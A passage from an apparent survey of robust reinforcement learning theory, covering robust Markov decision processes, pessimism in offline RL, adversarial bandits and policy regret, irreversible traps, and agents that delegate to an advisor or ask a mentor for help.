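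Without rectangularity, planning is much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for a general convex set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that approximating the worst case is also NP-hard. It also describes a compromise in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions and the worst case varies each factor separately. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows linked sets, but its regret bound is worse by a factor that depends on the distance to the nearest rectangular set.

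Wang and Si instead have the agent learn the true table as it acts. The table may be any member of the set, however its entries are linked, but it must never change. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than time under every table in the set, its long-run average is the best possible whichever table is true, so no policy can have a better worst case. Such policies exist if, roughly, the agent can always recover from a mistake. Wang and Si also construct a case where no condition of this kind holds and every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. The existence result does not cover the delivery robot's breakdowns, because they are permanent.

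An agent with a good long-run average can also perform poorly at first. Learning algorithms keep exploring, so their total reward over $T$ steps can fall short of $T$ times the robust average by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 over a million steps. Wang and Si reduce this shortfall to a constant with a policy that works in stages. In each stage, the agent follows the best policy for the worst-case table while testing whether its observations fit that table. If the test rejects the table, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The stages get longer and false alarms get rarer, so the expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs.

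Rectangular sets have one advantage over this approach, because their extra caution covers some of what the model leaves out. Suppose the robot's risk on the slow route depends on wear that the model does not track, and drifts between 0.5 and 1.5 percent a day. No fixed transition table is then correct, so Wang and Si's guarantee does not apply. But the robust Bellman equation ensures that, for every distribution in the set, each day's reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least $v(s)$ on average. Adding up these daily inequalities shows that the slow route still guarantees 7.05.

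### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must choose a policy using records that someone else collected, and it can't test actions that the records omit. If it picks the action with the best average, it is likely to pick one that was lucky. Suppose one action has succeeded 70 percent of the time over many trials, and a hundred others, each tried four times, have a true success rate of 50 percent. The probability that at least one of the hundred succeeded in all four trials is 99.8 percent. The agent will then choose such an action, expecting it to succeed every time, when it succeeds only half the time. Further trials would soon reveal the error, but an offline agent can't run them.

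Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate come from the same data. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate that reflects how uncertain it is. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. After $n$ independent trials, the true mean is within

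$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, two actions might compare as follows:

| Average reward | Trials | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The pessimistic agent takes the second action. It would switch to the first if that action still averaged 0.9 after 26 trials.

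For problems with several steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step, $H$. Let $\widehat{r}_h$ and $\widehat{P}_h$ be the estimated rewards and transition probabilities at step $h$. The agent computes

$$\widehat{Q}_h(s,a) = \widehat{r}_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \widehat{P}_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\widehat{V}_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

cuts off any value outside the possible range, and sets $\widehat{V}_h(s)$ to the largest $\widehat{Q}_h(s,a)$. Algorithms that explore often add a bonus of the same form to make uncertain actions more attractive, so the offline method only reverses its sign. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this one needs neither a prior nor a mentor.

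The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. When they do, the resulting policy $\widehat{\pi}$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\widehat{\pi}}(s_1) \ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The penalties ensure that no estimate is too high, so the agent's policy earns at least what the agent expects. An estimate can be too low, by up to $\Gamma_h$ because of the error and by another $\Gamma_h$ because of the penalty. This matters only along the best policy's path, since the agent passes that policy over only if another looks at least as good.

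The sum therefore depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits. In the two-action example, if the second action is best, the agent loses nothing, and the bound allows a loss of at most 0.14. If the first is best, the bound is 1.36, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. Jin and colleagues' theorem needs no coverage assumption, as *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021) notes, but its bound is useful only if the data cover the best policy's path.

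Jin and colleagues make this precise for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. They require $K$ recorded episodes to cover the best policy's features, at every step, at least as well as some fixed fraction of $K$ episodes of that policy would. The loss is then at most of the order of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms, so four times as many episodes halve the bound. The records don't have to cover anything else. They can come from people who acted badly, as long as the good actions appear often enough, and the agent may then do much better than those people. But if the best treatment plan includes a drug in the third week that no recorded patient received, more records of the same kind won't help.

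Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence, because for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of about $dH$, again up to logarithms.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods need the truth to lie within the limits they set. Grand-Clément notes that if a random dataset determines the uncertainty set, the robust policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that the set contains the true table. The set must contain the true value of every entry at once, which takes wider margins than containing just one. With 100 state-action pairs, separate 95 percent intervals with independent errors would all contain their true values less than 1 percent of the time. For 95 percent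 confidence in all 100, intervals computed from Hoeffding's inequality must each be about 50 percent wider.

The guarantee fails if the true model is outside the set. For example, if the slow route actually causes a breakdown on 10 percent of days, the robot's return is 4.21, below the guaranteed 7.05.

An offline agent's records must also come from the environment in which it will act. Jin and colleagues assume that, given the recorded state and action, each reward and next state follows that environment's own probabilities. The data collectors may use anything recorded so far to choose actions, but not relevant facts they leave out of the records. For example, doctors might give a new drug mainly to patients who look strong, without noting how the patients look. The drug would then seem to work better than it does, and more records would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

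Appel and Kosoy observe that in most research on reinforcement learning with robust Markov decision processes, the uncertainty sets are balls around a nominal model, and the agent trains in that model. Typically, a robot trains in a simulator and then works in the physical world. This requires a simulator that is accurate enough and that the agent can represent exactly. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns the uncertainty sets from the real environment, so it needs neither balls nor a simulator.

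The nominal model also determines which kinds of error the agent can consider. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, note that robust Markov decision processes typically leave the rewards or transition probabilities uncertain but assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. Allowing a wider range of transition probabilities can account for a road that is more dangerous than estimated, but it does not represent a predictor that fills a box according to what the agent would choose.

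## How set-valued models differ from adversarial environments

A robust planner can fail if the truth lies outside its uncertainty set, and a learner with set-valued models needs at least one of them to be true. Adversarial learning theory has no such requirement. The rewards can be anything, as if an adversary had picked them, and an agent can still be proved to do well by a certain standard, so it may not need models.

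### Learning without a model

In an adversarial bandit problem, the agent has $K$ actions and plays $T$ rounds. In each round, the environment fixes a reward $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every action. The agent then chooses a distribution $p_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from it, and sees only that action's reward. The rewards may drift, follow a pattern or depend on the agent's past actions. The environment may even set them using the agent's algorithm, but not the result of the current draw.

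No agent can guarantee a good total, because every reward might be 0. The theory therefore compares the agent with the best single action on the sequence of rewards that occurred. The shortfall is the hindsight regret, which the literature also calls external regret:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\right].$$

The standard algorithm, EXP3, keeps a running estimate of how much each action would have lost, where the loss $\ell_t(a)$ is $1 - r_t(a)$. The agent observes only one loss per round, so it divides that loss by the probability of having observed it:

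$$\hat{\ell}_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)} \ \text{ if } a = a_t, \qquad \hat{\ell}_t(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the agent takes an action with probability 0.2 and the action's loss is 1, it records an estimated loss of 5 when it takes the action and 0 when it doesn't, so the estimate is right on average. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta \hat{L}(a)}$, where $\hat{L}(a)$ is the action's total estimated loss so far and $\eta$ is a small learning rate.

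The proof resembles the one that limits the loss of a Bayesian mixture. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights $e^{-\eta \hat{L}(a)}$ over all actions. It starts at $K$ and can never be smaller than the weight of the best action alone. Each round multiplies $W$ by at most

$$\exp\left(-\eta \sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat{\ell}_t(a) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat{\ell}_t(a)^2\right).$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's draws gives

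$$\text{hindsight regret} \ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat{\ell}_t(a)^2\right].$$

The squared estimates look dangerous, because the estimate for an unlikely action can be huge. But the agent makes that estimate only with probability $p_t(a)$, so on average the action contributes $p_t(a)\cdot p_t(a)\cdot \ell_t(a)^2/p_t(a)^2 = \ell_t(a)^2$, which is at most 1. The inner sum is therefore at most $K$ on average. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$ gives a bound of

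$$\sqrt{2\,TK\ln K}.$$

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 167, or less than 0.02 per round. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a bound of the same form with a constant factor of 7 instead of 2.

The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from and uses only the agent's own randomness. The best achievable rate is $\sqrt{KT}$, which Kosoy notes is also the best rate when each action has a fixed distribution of rewards. Dropping the statistical assumption therefore does not worsen the worst-case rate.

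The bound also covers set-valued models. If the environment satisfies a model, each action earns at least its guaranteed reward on average in every round, so the best fixed action earns at least $T$ times the model's maximin value over $T$ rounds. An agent with low hindsight regret therefore has low maximin regret (its shortfall from that total) against every true model, including models nobody has thought of. For a problem with a few actions and separate rounds, this is a strong reason not to use models.

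The factor $K$ is a problem when there are many actions, because EXP3 treats actions as unrelated and has to try each of them. With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 525,000, although the agent can't lose more than 10,000. When the agent chooses among policies instead of single actions, $K$ becomes the number of policies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls the situation hopeless for large finite classes of policies, and impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite ones.

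A set-valued model relates the outcomes of different actions, so regret in robust linear bandits can be of order $\sqrt{T}$ even with infinitely many actions. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the set of actions and the set of outcomes are both balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. They also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard.

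### A guessing game

In problems that both methods can handle, hindsight regret is often the more demanding measure. Suppose the agent guesses heads or tails in each round and earns 1 if it is right. The environment produces heads with probability 0.7 in every round, whatever the agent does.

| Benchmark | Reward per round | Total over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee with no knowledge of the environment | 0.5 | 5,000 |
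| Maximin value of the model "heads at least 60 percent" | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| Best fixed guess in hindsight | 0.7 | 7,000 |

The agent achieves the first guarantee by tossing a fair coin that the environment can't predict, and the second by always guessing heads. An agent that earned exactly 6,000 would have no regret against the model but a hindsight regret of 1,000. EXP3 earns at least 6,833 on average without needing the model. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is an easier benchmark than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

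A richer class of models can close the gap. Suppose the class contains a model "heads at least $q$" for every $q$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. As with the fluctuating slot machine, an agent with low regret against every model must then earn nearly the highest true floor, which here is 0.7.

But the class can do this only if the tendency holds in every round. Suppose the environment plays 7,000 heads followed by 3,000 tails. Every model with $q$ above 0 is false, because it fails during the tails. The only remaining guarantee is the 0.5 from tossing a coin, while the best fixed guess still earns 0.7. Hindsight regret depends only on the total numbers of heads and tails, not their order.

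### When the environment reacts

In the guessing game, the agent's guesses had no effect on later rounds. Such an environment is oblivious, and the weather is a typical example. A reactive environment, which the literature calls an adaptive adversary, can respond to what the agent has done.

Hindsight regret is harder to interpret when the environment reacts to the agent, because the formula changes only the current action and keeps the history that the agent's actual actions produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that this describes a peculiar situation, in which the environment responds to the agent's actual actions while the agent secretly plays different ones.

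A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the consequence. In each round the agent and an opponent both choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent's reward is:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 6,000, while one that always defects earns about 2,000 (1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round).

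Hindsight regret ranks these agents in the wrong order. The first agent has a regret of 4,000, because the opponent cooperated with it in every round and defecting against those same moves would have earned 10,000. The second agent has zero regret, because the opponent nearly always defected and cooperating against a defector earns nothing.

Any algorithm with low hindsight regret makes the same mistake. In any single round, defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. An agent whose hindsight regret is at most 167 can therefore cooperate in at most about 830 of the 10,000 rounds on average. Even if it spaces those rounds as well as possible, it earns no more than about 2,500. EXP3 satisfies its regret bound here but still earns less than half of what it would by always cooperating.

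Policy regret corrects the comparison by asking what the agent would have earned if it had played one action from the start and the environment had reacted to that. If $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the reward in round $t$ after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$, the policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

Against tit-for-tat, the cooperator's policy regret is 0 and the defector's is about 4,000. No agent can do well by both measures of regret, because only an agent that nearly always cooperates can earn close to 0.6 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) proves that in some environments, any sequence of actions whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ by one measure has regret proportional to $T$ by the other.

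Policy regret is a better measure for reactive environments, but no algorithm can keep it low in all of them. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari uses only the agent's first action. Any agent takes some action $y$ first with positive probability $p$. Consider an environment where the reward in every later round is 0 if the agent began with $y$, and 1 otherwise. Ignoring the first round, the agent loses $pT$ on average, while any fixed action other than $y$ would have lost nothing. If there are only two actions, the agent takes one of them first with probability at least one half, so with that action as $y$ it loses at least half of the available reward on average. Its hindsight regret is 0, because all actions give the same reward after the first round.

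The environment in this proof is a trap, like the two doors that defeat an infra-Bayesian agent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari exclude traps by assuming that the environment responds only to the agent's last $m$ actions. For tit-for-tat, $m$ is 1. Their method plays the same action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and passes only the average result to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the environment behaves as if the agent had always played that action, so most of the average is accurate. If $R(J)$ bounds the ordinary algorithm's hindsight regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

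$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For EXP3 with batches of 24 rounds, this comes to about 1,260 over 10,000 rounds of tit-for-tat. The agent is then guaranteed at least 4,700 on average, compared with at most 2,500 for plain EXP3. With the best batch size, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a later lower bound showing that no bandit algorithm can achieve a better rate.

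An agent with a set-valued model may still defect against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the model describes each round separately, it must allow tit-for-tat to cooperate or defect in any round, whatever the agent does in that round. Under that model, cooperating guarantees a payoff of 0 and defecting guarantees 0.2, so the maximin choice is again to defect. To do better, the agent needs a model of how one round affects the next, such as an infra-Bayesian law over whole histories.

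Such a law can still leave most of the opponent's behaviour unspecified. For example, it might require only that the opponent cooperate with probability at least 0.9 after the agent cooperates, and permit anything after the agent defects. Always cooperating then guarantees 0.54 per round after the first, and no other policy guarantees more in the long run. The agent can restore this guarantee by cooperating once, so the law contains no trap. If the law belongs to a learnable class, a patient agent will earn nearly 0.54 per round or more. Tit-for-tat satisfies the law, as does an opponent that follows some elaborate strategy after each defection.

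### Exponential lower bounds

When each round is an episode of several steps, hindsight regret becomes a problem even if the opponent forgets everything between episodes. Appel and Kosoy give this as a reason for measuring regret against the maximin value. They cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues, whose regret bound for robust Markov decision processes they improved. The theorem is about Markov games in which the agent doesn't see the opponent's actions. A Markov game is a Markov decision process in which an opponent's actions also affect the rewards and the next state.

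The proof uses a combination lock. Each episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the agent is in one of two rooms with two doors. It gets the high reward at the end only if it takes the right door every time. A secret string of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines which door is right in each room. But the opponent randomly swaps the room labels in every episode, so the agent can't tell from the next room's label whether its last door was right, and its only useful feedback is the final reward.

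One fixed policy opens the lock in every episode, but the agent has to find it among $2^H$ combinations by trial and error. For any algorithm, there is a game of this kind in which the hindsight regret over $T$ episodes is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H T},\ T\right\}.$$

With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. The games are otherwise tiny, with at most two states per step, two actions for the agent and four for the opponent. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent lacks information.

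*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) contains an even simpler example, in which the agent has nothing to learn. The opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, and the agent earns 1 if its last action matches the last toss, so every agent earns one half on average. But suppose the benchmark includes policies that base the last action on the earlier tosses. If there are far fewer episodes than possible sequences of earlier tosses, most sequences occur only once, and some policy happens to match the last toss after each of them. In hindsight, the best policy earns at least three quarters per episode. Because of these coincidences alone, the agent's regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is at least $T/4$ unless $T$ reaches $2^{H-2}$, which is about 270 million episodes for 30 steps.

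Tian and colleagues avoid both problems by using the minimax value instead, which is the most the agent can guarantee against any opponent. In the lock, an opponent could always withhold the high reward, so an agent that never finds the combination has no regret. For the coin-tossing opponent, the minimax value is one half, which the agent earns from the start.

For the lock, however, the lower benchmark leaves out reward that the agent really loses. If the agent had a separate model for each secret string, the true model's maximin value would be the high reward, and the agent would again need to search through $2^H$ combinations to have low regret. Maximin regret avoids the exponential bound only if the class of models leaves out such locks.

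Other benchmarks lie between these extremes. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the imagined opponent can choose, at each state, only among the behaviours that the real opponent used there in some episode. In the guessing game, if the probability of heads varied between 0.6 and 0.8, this benchmark would be 0.6. If the probability varied between 0.3 and 0.7, the benchmark would be 0.5. The benchmark is the maximin value of the smallest credal set that contains everything the environment did. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the value of the best policy in hindsight.

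Earlier algorithms had regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, partly because their estimates of later losses were slow to reflect changes in the opponent's behavior. Suppose a state has a loss of 0 for 990,000 rounds and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 rounds, the decisions that lead to this state take into account a total loss of at most 100 instead of 10,000. Liu and colleagues instead keep a large collection of candidate predictions, each with its own policy, and reweight them as evidence comes in. Their algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but its running time is exponential in the number of states.

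### What the imagined adversary may see

These results all depend on what information the environment has when it acts. Liu and colleagues let the opponent see the agent's policy for the coming episode, including the probability of each action, but not the random draws. Even this information can let an environment increase the agent's losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an environment that simulates EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability with which EXP3 would take it. This pushes the probabilities towards equality, so with two actions EXP3 loses about one half per round. An agent that kept playing one action would lose less and less, because the simulated EXP3 would lower the probability of an action that kept incurring losses.

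An environment that also sees the draw can make every guess in the guessing game wrong. The agent then earns nothing, but its hindsight regret is 0, because the environment would have made any fixed guess wrong too.

In the robust bandits that Kosoy and Pathak study, the environment chooses its distribution after it sees the action. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy's agent therefore faces a more powerful adversary, but its regret bound uses a weaker benchmark. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, the most it can guarantee in the guessing game is 0 if the environment sees the guess first and 0.5 if it doesn't. A guarantee of 0 against the stronger adversary doesn't imply a guarantee of 0.5 against the weaker one, so neither result replaces the other.

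The agent recovers the guarantee of 0.5 if an unforeseeable coin toss counts as a separate action, as in the betting game with Omega. Treating the toss this way is accurate when the opponent can watch the agent but not its random number generator, and inaccurate when the opponent has a copy of the generator's seed.

Neither framework requires the environment to be hostile. Arora, Dekel and Tewari formally define an adversary as a sequence of loss functions fixed before the game begins, though each function may depend on the agent's actions. A result that holds for every adversary therefore holds for every such sequence, including one that describes the weather. A maximin regret bound likewise applies to every environment that the model allows, because a bound on the worst case also bounds all the others.

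Researchers can also restrict the adversary and keep the hindsight benchmark. A smoothed adversary, which Kosoy and Pathak describe as a special case of their setting, can't make any outcome much more likely than it is under a baseline distribution. If the baseline has 100 equally likely outcomes and the limit is ten times the baseline, no outcome can have a probability above 10 percent. The distributions that meet this limit form a credal set, but the agent knows the set in advance and has to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight. In online learning, this restriction makes the problem as easy as learning from independent samples.

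Many opponents are self-interested rather than malicious, and Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that this can remove the conflict between the two kinds of regret. Suppose both players use algorithms, such as EXP3, that have low hindsight regret and whose choices change little in response to a few recent rounds. Then both also have low policy regret, if the comparison lets the opponent react only to a limited number of recent moves. But they can still do badly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where they soon defect in almost every round and earn about 0.2 each, because a few rounds of cooperation by one would hardly affect the other.

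## What the true environment has to satisfy

An adversarial bandit algorithm requires almost no assumptions about its environment, but low hindsight regret can mean very little when the environment reacts to the agent. Each of the other methods has a different guarantee that depends on an assumption about the true environment.

| Framework | Condition on the environment | What the agent observes | Guarantee |
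|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | It is one of the hypotheses | Every observation on its own path | Forecasts merge with the truth on that path |
| Robust predictor | It satisfies a model in a countable class | Every observation | Forecasts approach every true model |
| Robust bandit | It satisfies a model in the class in every round | The outcome of the chosen action | Average reward near the highest true maximin value, or above it |
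| Infra-Bayesian agent | It satisfies a law in a learnable class | Its own history, with rewards | The same, for a patient agent over one history |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | It is one of the hypotheses, and rewards stay above a positive minimum | Rewards, and the mentor's actions when it defers | A policy eventually as good as the mentor's from where the agent stands |
| Robust planner | Its transition probabilities lie in a known set | The current state | A minimum return |
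| Offline pessimism | It produced the records, and the penalties cover the errors | Fixed records | A loss limited by the uncertainty on the best policy's path |
| Adversarial bandit | Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | The reward of the chosen action | Low hindsight regret |

### True models that guarantee nothing

Partial realizability is a much weaker condition than realizability. Appel and Kosoy note that an exact Markov description of the real world would need astronomically many states. A set-valued model can still be true of such a world if it coarsens the description, specifying a few regularities and allowing every distribution that has them.

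Any agent can ensure that its class contains a true model by adding the model that allows every distribution, which is true of every environment. But that model's maximin value is the lowest possible reward, so every agent has low regret against it. For low regret to guarantee a good reward, the class must also contain a true model with a high maximin value, and no theorem can establish this in advance.

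One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a self-driving car whose sensors cover only its surroundings, so that unknown objects can enter the area in ways that change with the day and the place. Suppose that the sensors reach 60 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its highest safe speed depends on what the model allows:

| What may enter | Highest speed at which the car can always stop in time |
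|---|---|
| Stationary objects, at the edge of sensor range | 97 km/h |
| Objects that approach from the edge at up to 10 metres per second | 67 km/h |
| Any object, anywhere | 0 km/h |

Each model in the table allows everything the one above it does, so it is at least as likely to be true and never permits a higher speed. Under the safest assumption, the car stays parked. A learning agent could have all three models in its class and find out which ones hold, but it might have to drive at 97 km/h and fail to stop before it discovered that an object can approach.

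### Truths just outside the set

A model is false if the environment violates it even slightly. For example, in one model every odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. If one copy in a thousand fails, that model is false, and the theorem on robust prediction no longer covers it.

The damage from a small violation can take a long time to appear. Suppose a model gives an arm a floor of 0.70, but the arm pays a dollar with probability 0.69. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm discards a model when its accumulated inaccuracy passes a threshold, which was 12.2 in the earlier example with 1,000 models. If the forecasts settle at 0.69, each pull adds about 0.00006 to that inaccuracy, so the algorithm keeps the model for about 200,000 pulls. After that, the agent must rely on the weaker models that remain. If the next floor in the class is 0.5, the guarantee falls to 0.5, although the arm still pays $0.69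 on average.

The obvious remedy is to widen each set to include every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of one of its members, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, each action's guaranteed reward falls by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model is true and the floor of 0.70 becomes 0.69, so the guaranteed reward over 10,000 rounds falls by at most 100.

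Widening can cost far more when one step affects the next. Suppose that under some law a policy earns 1 at every step and never enters a trap. Widening the law by 0.01 at every step allows a 1 percent chance of falling into the trap each time, after which the reward is 0 forever. The policy's guaranteed value drops from 1 to

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma},$$

which is about 0.50 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. The more patient the agent, the less the widened law guarantees. The margin of error therefore has to be much smaller wherever a mistake would be permanent, and an agent that avoids such places has little data about them.

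Other researchers keep single-valued models and add a term to the regret bound proportional to $T$ and to the distance between the true environment and the class. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. For example, a model of a car might be accurate on dry roads and useless on ice. Its largest error is close to 1, so the extra term is as large as the total reward. A set-valued model can have narrow sets for dry roads and allow anything on ice, so it still gives a good guarantee for every trip that avoids ice. The same objection applies to widening all the sets by an equal amount.

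### Two worlds

Even an agent with the true environment in its hypothesis class can fail if the environment may contain traps. For example, the agent might be in one of two worlds. In the A-world, starting with action A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and starting with B gives 0 forever. In the B-world, these rewards are swapped. If the agent starts with A with probability $p$, its expected regret per step is $1-p$ in the A-world and $p$ in the B-world. These add up to 1, so no policy has expected regret per step below one half in both worlds. With ten actions and ten worlds, each with a different good action, every policy has expected regret per step of at least 0.9 in at least one world.

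None of the frameworks gets around this:

- A Bayesian who gives the A-world a prior of 0.9 starts with A, and loses everything if the B-world is real.
- An infra-Bayesian with a separate law for each world cannot learn the class. Merging the worlds into one law makes the regret zero, but only because the merged law guarantees 0 to a deterministic policy, or one half if the agent can toss a coin that the environment cannot foresee.
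- An adversarial bandit algorithm can have low hindsight regret and still earn nothing.
- A robust planner whose set contains both worlds can guarantee no more than the merged law does.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It classifies the ways around it by what they assume: that the agent can recover from every error, knows enough in advance to avoid the fatal ones, or can get help.

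### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Many theorems assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so that no mistake is final. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an algorithm designed for such environments will, if it explores at random, eventually enter every trap it encounters. An agent that explores on 1 percent of its steps, by tossing a coin between a safe action and a fatal one, lasts 200 steps on average.

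Other theorems divide time into episodes, and in one version the environment returns to its initial state after each episode. This makes a finite class of set-valued models, or laws, easy to learn, because the agent can treat each law's best policy as a bandit arm and run EXP3. As in ordinary bandits, low hindsight regret then implies low maximin regret. With 10 laws, 10,000 episodes and rewards between 0 and 1 per episode, the bound on total regret is 679. Although acceptable in a simulator, this bound is too weak for surgery because it allows hundreds of episodes to end in disaster.

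In another version, the environment never resets, and the benchmark for each episode is the best the agent could still do given its earlier actions. Falling into a trap therefore counts against the agent only in the episode where it happens. Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this category.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's own proposal assumes neither resets nor an absence of traps. At any step, the agent may delegate to an advisor, who acts on its behalf, and then observe the advisor's action and the resulting state. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that in every state it takes only actions that preserve the highest achievable long-run value, and takes an optimal action with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. This requires little skill. In a bandit problem, where no action is fatal, an advisor who picks at random is sane, so an agent that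 always delegated could get very little reward.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and it drops any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends. But it takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

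In the two-world example, a sane advisor never starts with B in the A-world or with A in the B-world. Neither action passes the test, so the agent delegates. If the advisor takes A, that one delegation rules out the B-world, and the agent can take A itself from then on. Without delegating, the agent could have learned this only by trying an action that could have been catastrophic.

Kosoy proves that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 million steps, these expressions are 0.01 and 100. The regret bound also contains the factor

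$$\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how much recoverable errors cost. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{t} = 1$, this factor is about 3,200. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative for horizons below $10^{14}$ steps. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely in this setting, but not that it can do so in a reasonable time.

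The test is useless if the advisor might take any action by mistake, as is Cohen and Hutter's corollary about actions the mentor would never take. Kosoy excludes this by requiring the advisor to be sane under every hypothesis. A demonstrator is still easier to trust than a supervisor who watches and intervenes, because, as Cohen and Hutter observe, a human might not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is too complex for the human ever to stumble into.

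### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent needs the true environment on its list. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list with an assumption about similarity. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $c_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in round $t$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action. The agent never observes these probabilities. Local generalization is the assumption that for any two inputs,

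$$\left| c_t(x, m(x)) - c_t(x, m(x')) \right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Advice about one input is therefore almost as good for a similar input.

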